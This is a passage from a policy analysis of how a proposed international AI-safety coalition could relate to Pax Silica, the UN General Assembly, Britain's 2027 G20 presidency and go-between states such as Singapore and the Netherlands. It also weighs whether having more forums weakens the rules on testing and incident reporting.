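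The eight do not include countries that signed only the statement on AI opportunity. Brookings and The National report that all 35 signatories of that statement were states. If so, at least 11 countries signed it without being members. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the text without the signatories' names, so it is unclear how many of the other 12 September signatories are among them.

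The few signatures available do not show that membership of Pax Silica makes governments less willing to press for safety. All eight countries that asked for mandatory testing in September were already members. Three of them (Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) then accepted duties in the Paris Call, compared with two of the 12 non-members (Bahrain and Canada). But the numbers are tiny and France had chosen whom to invite, so they do not prove that membership is harmless.

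If members weaken the coalition's commitments, they are more likely to do it in private. A government that hopes for early access to the next American model could sign a general call for control and then object when officials propose a deadline. The coalition would notice this only if it kept a record of which commitments each member had refused.

Members of the international network of AI safety institutes could also raise safety within the group led by Washington. Six of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration belong to the network: Australia, Britain, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They could propose that the working group on security use the network's testing methods and exchange warnings about AI agents that break into computers. Helberg already describes the danger in terms of cyber security, so the Americans would probably be more receptive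 to this than to a proposal about loss of control, even if both covered the same incidents. If they accept only supply-chain topics, a safety coalition will have to do the rest of its work elsewhere.

### Ways to connect a coalition to other forums

#### Leaving the door open

The September call is open to other governments, but so far they can take part only by endorsing the whole text. Pax Silica offers several levels of participation. More than 12 affiliate countries took part in its June summit, 35 countries signed the opportunity statement, 24 belong to the group, and ten signed the November declaration at once. A government can start at the level it finds comfortable and take on more later. A safety coalition could similarly have observers, endorsers and full members.

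Pax Silica also included Taiwan, despite the dispute over its status, by having it endorse the principles through a separate joint statement. A safety coalition that needs the cooperation of Taiwan's chipmakers could do the same, although China would probably object and might then refuse to deal with the coalition.

#### Taking a finished text to the UN

Any UN member can propose a resolution in the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Resolutions are not normally binding, but one could spread a rule that a small group of countries had already tried. The Assembly can also adopt a text that a few countries have blocked in another forum. Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the final negotiating conference in March 2013, and the Assembly adopted it by a large majority a few days later.

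A coalition could first agree on a one-page incident form, use it for a few months and present it at the UN dialogue in May 2027. Delegates would then be discussing something that already works in several countries. Asianet Newsable quotes António Guterres welcoming the September call, but his term as secretary-general ends in December 2026, so the call's supporters also need to win over his successor. Another reason to bring a narrow proposal is that participants in the Brookings discussion doubted the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on a specific problem, such as responding to incidents involving open-weight models.

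#### Using Britain's G20 year

The G20 brings the United States and China together with the EU and five countries that signed the September call: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Britain will chair it in 2027 and wants AI at the forefront.

The chair can put a subject on the agenda, commission work from officials and write the first draft, but the G20 works by consensus, so the chair cannot make anyone accept the result. After Trump's speech in Shenzhen, a British proposal for worldwide testing rules would almost certainly fail. Britain might do better to propose a common definition of a serious incident, or a promise that each country will name an emergency contact. Both would support the US-China channel instead of competing with it. Chatham House reports that the British government is considering a law to make companies report serious AI incidents, so Britain could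 offer its own definition as a model.

A coalition cannot simply rely on Britain's G20 presidency, because Britain has not signed the September call. Finland and Norway would first have to persuade Britain to join, or at least to sponsor one proposal. They have little time, because G20 officials begin planning their meetings early in the year.

#### Go-betweens

Singapore is well placed to carry ideas between groups. It signed the September call, belongs to Pax Silica and has led joint tests in the network of safety institutes. It could host a technical meeting that American and Chinese experts attend without their governments having to negotiate an invitation. But it also signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose signatories want to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". Chinese officials may reasonably think this refers to China and become more careful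 about what they tell Singapore.

The Netherlands is a less obvious candidate for go-between. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, and his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting international governance of military AI and a role for the UN. Berendsen also opposed an American bill to tighten limits on exports of chipmaking equipment to China, according to El Balad's Arabic-language report, *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. The United States and China both want something from the Dutch company ASML, which gives the Dutch government a hearing in Washington and Beijing but also exposes it to pressure. A coalition should use more than one go-between and ask them to pass on specific questions rather than general goodwill.

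### Whether more forums mean weaker rules

Adding a coalition to this list gives governments one more forum on the same subject, and each government can choose the one that requires the least. A minister who does not want to require testing could point to the Pax Silica statement on pro-growth regulation, even after signing a call for mandatory tests. A company could file a voluntary report under the Hiroshima process and argue that it has done enough. The division between forums can also become political. Several participants in the Brookings discussion feared that Pax Silica and China's organisation would together turn AI governance into a contest between two camps.

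Incompatible definitions are a less obvious problem. If the coalition counts every unauthorised intrusion as a serious incident and the US-China channel counts only intrusions that cause physical harm, nobody can add up the reports or see a trend. The Brookings participants raised this concern about reporting laws and noted that California and New York had coordinated their definitions.

The usual reply is that parallel forums can divide the labour. The UN panel can assess evidence for every country, the OECD can collect company reports, and Washington and Beijing can warn each other in a crisis. A coalition can test models and try out rules that the larger forums are not ready to accept. Ingul made a related argument to the Friends Group, speaking mainly about online fraud. She accepted that companies have a genuine concern about the cost of following different national rules, but said the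 answer "cannot be less accountability" and asked for smarter, shared accountability instead. Her point applies equally to model testing.

This reply is convincing when the forums have different jobs, but much less so when two set standards for the same thing. A single forum would not necessarily have stronger rules. The New Delhi declaration covers far more countries than the September call but contains no safety rules for countries to avoid. The greater risk is probably that officials waste time on duplicate reports and meetings.

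A coalition can reduce both problems in its founding text. It could use the OECD's classification of AI incidents and add only the details its members need. Members could also promise not to use another forum's weaker standard as an excuse for failing to meet a duty they accepted in the coalition. A government could still leave, but the excuse would be harder to use while it remained a member. If the G20 or the UN later adopts a good incident form, the coalition should drop its own version and spend the staff time on testing.
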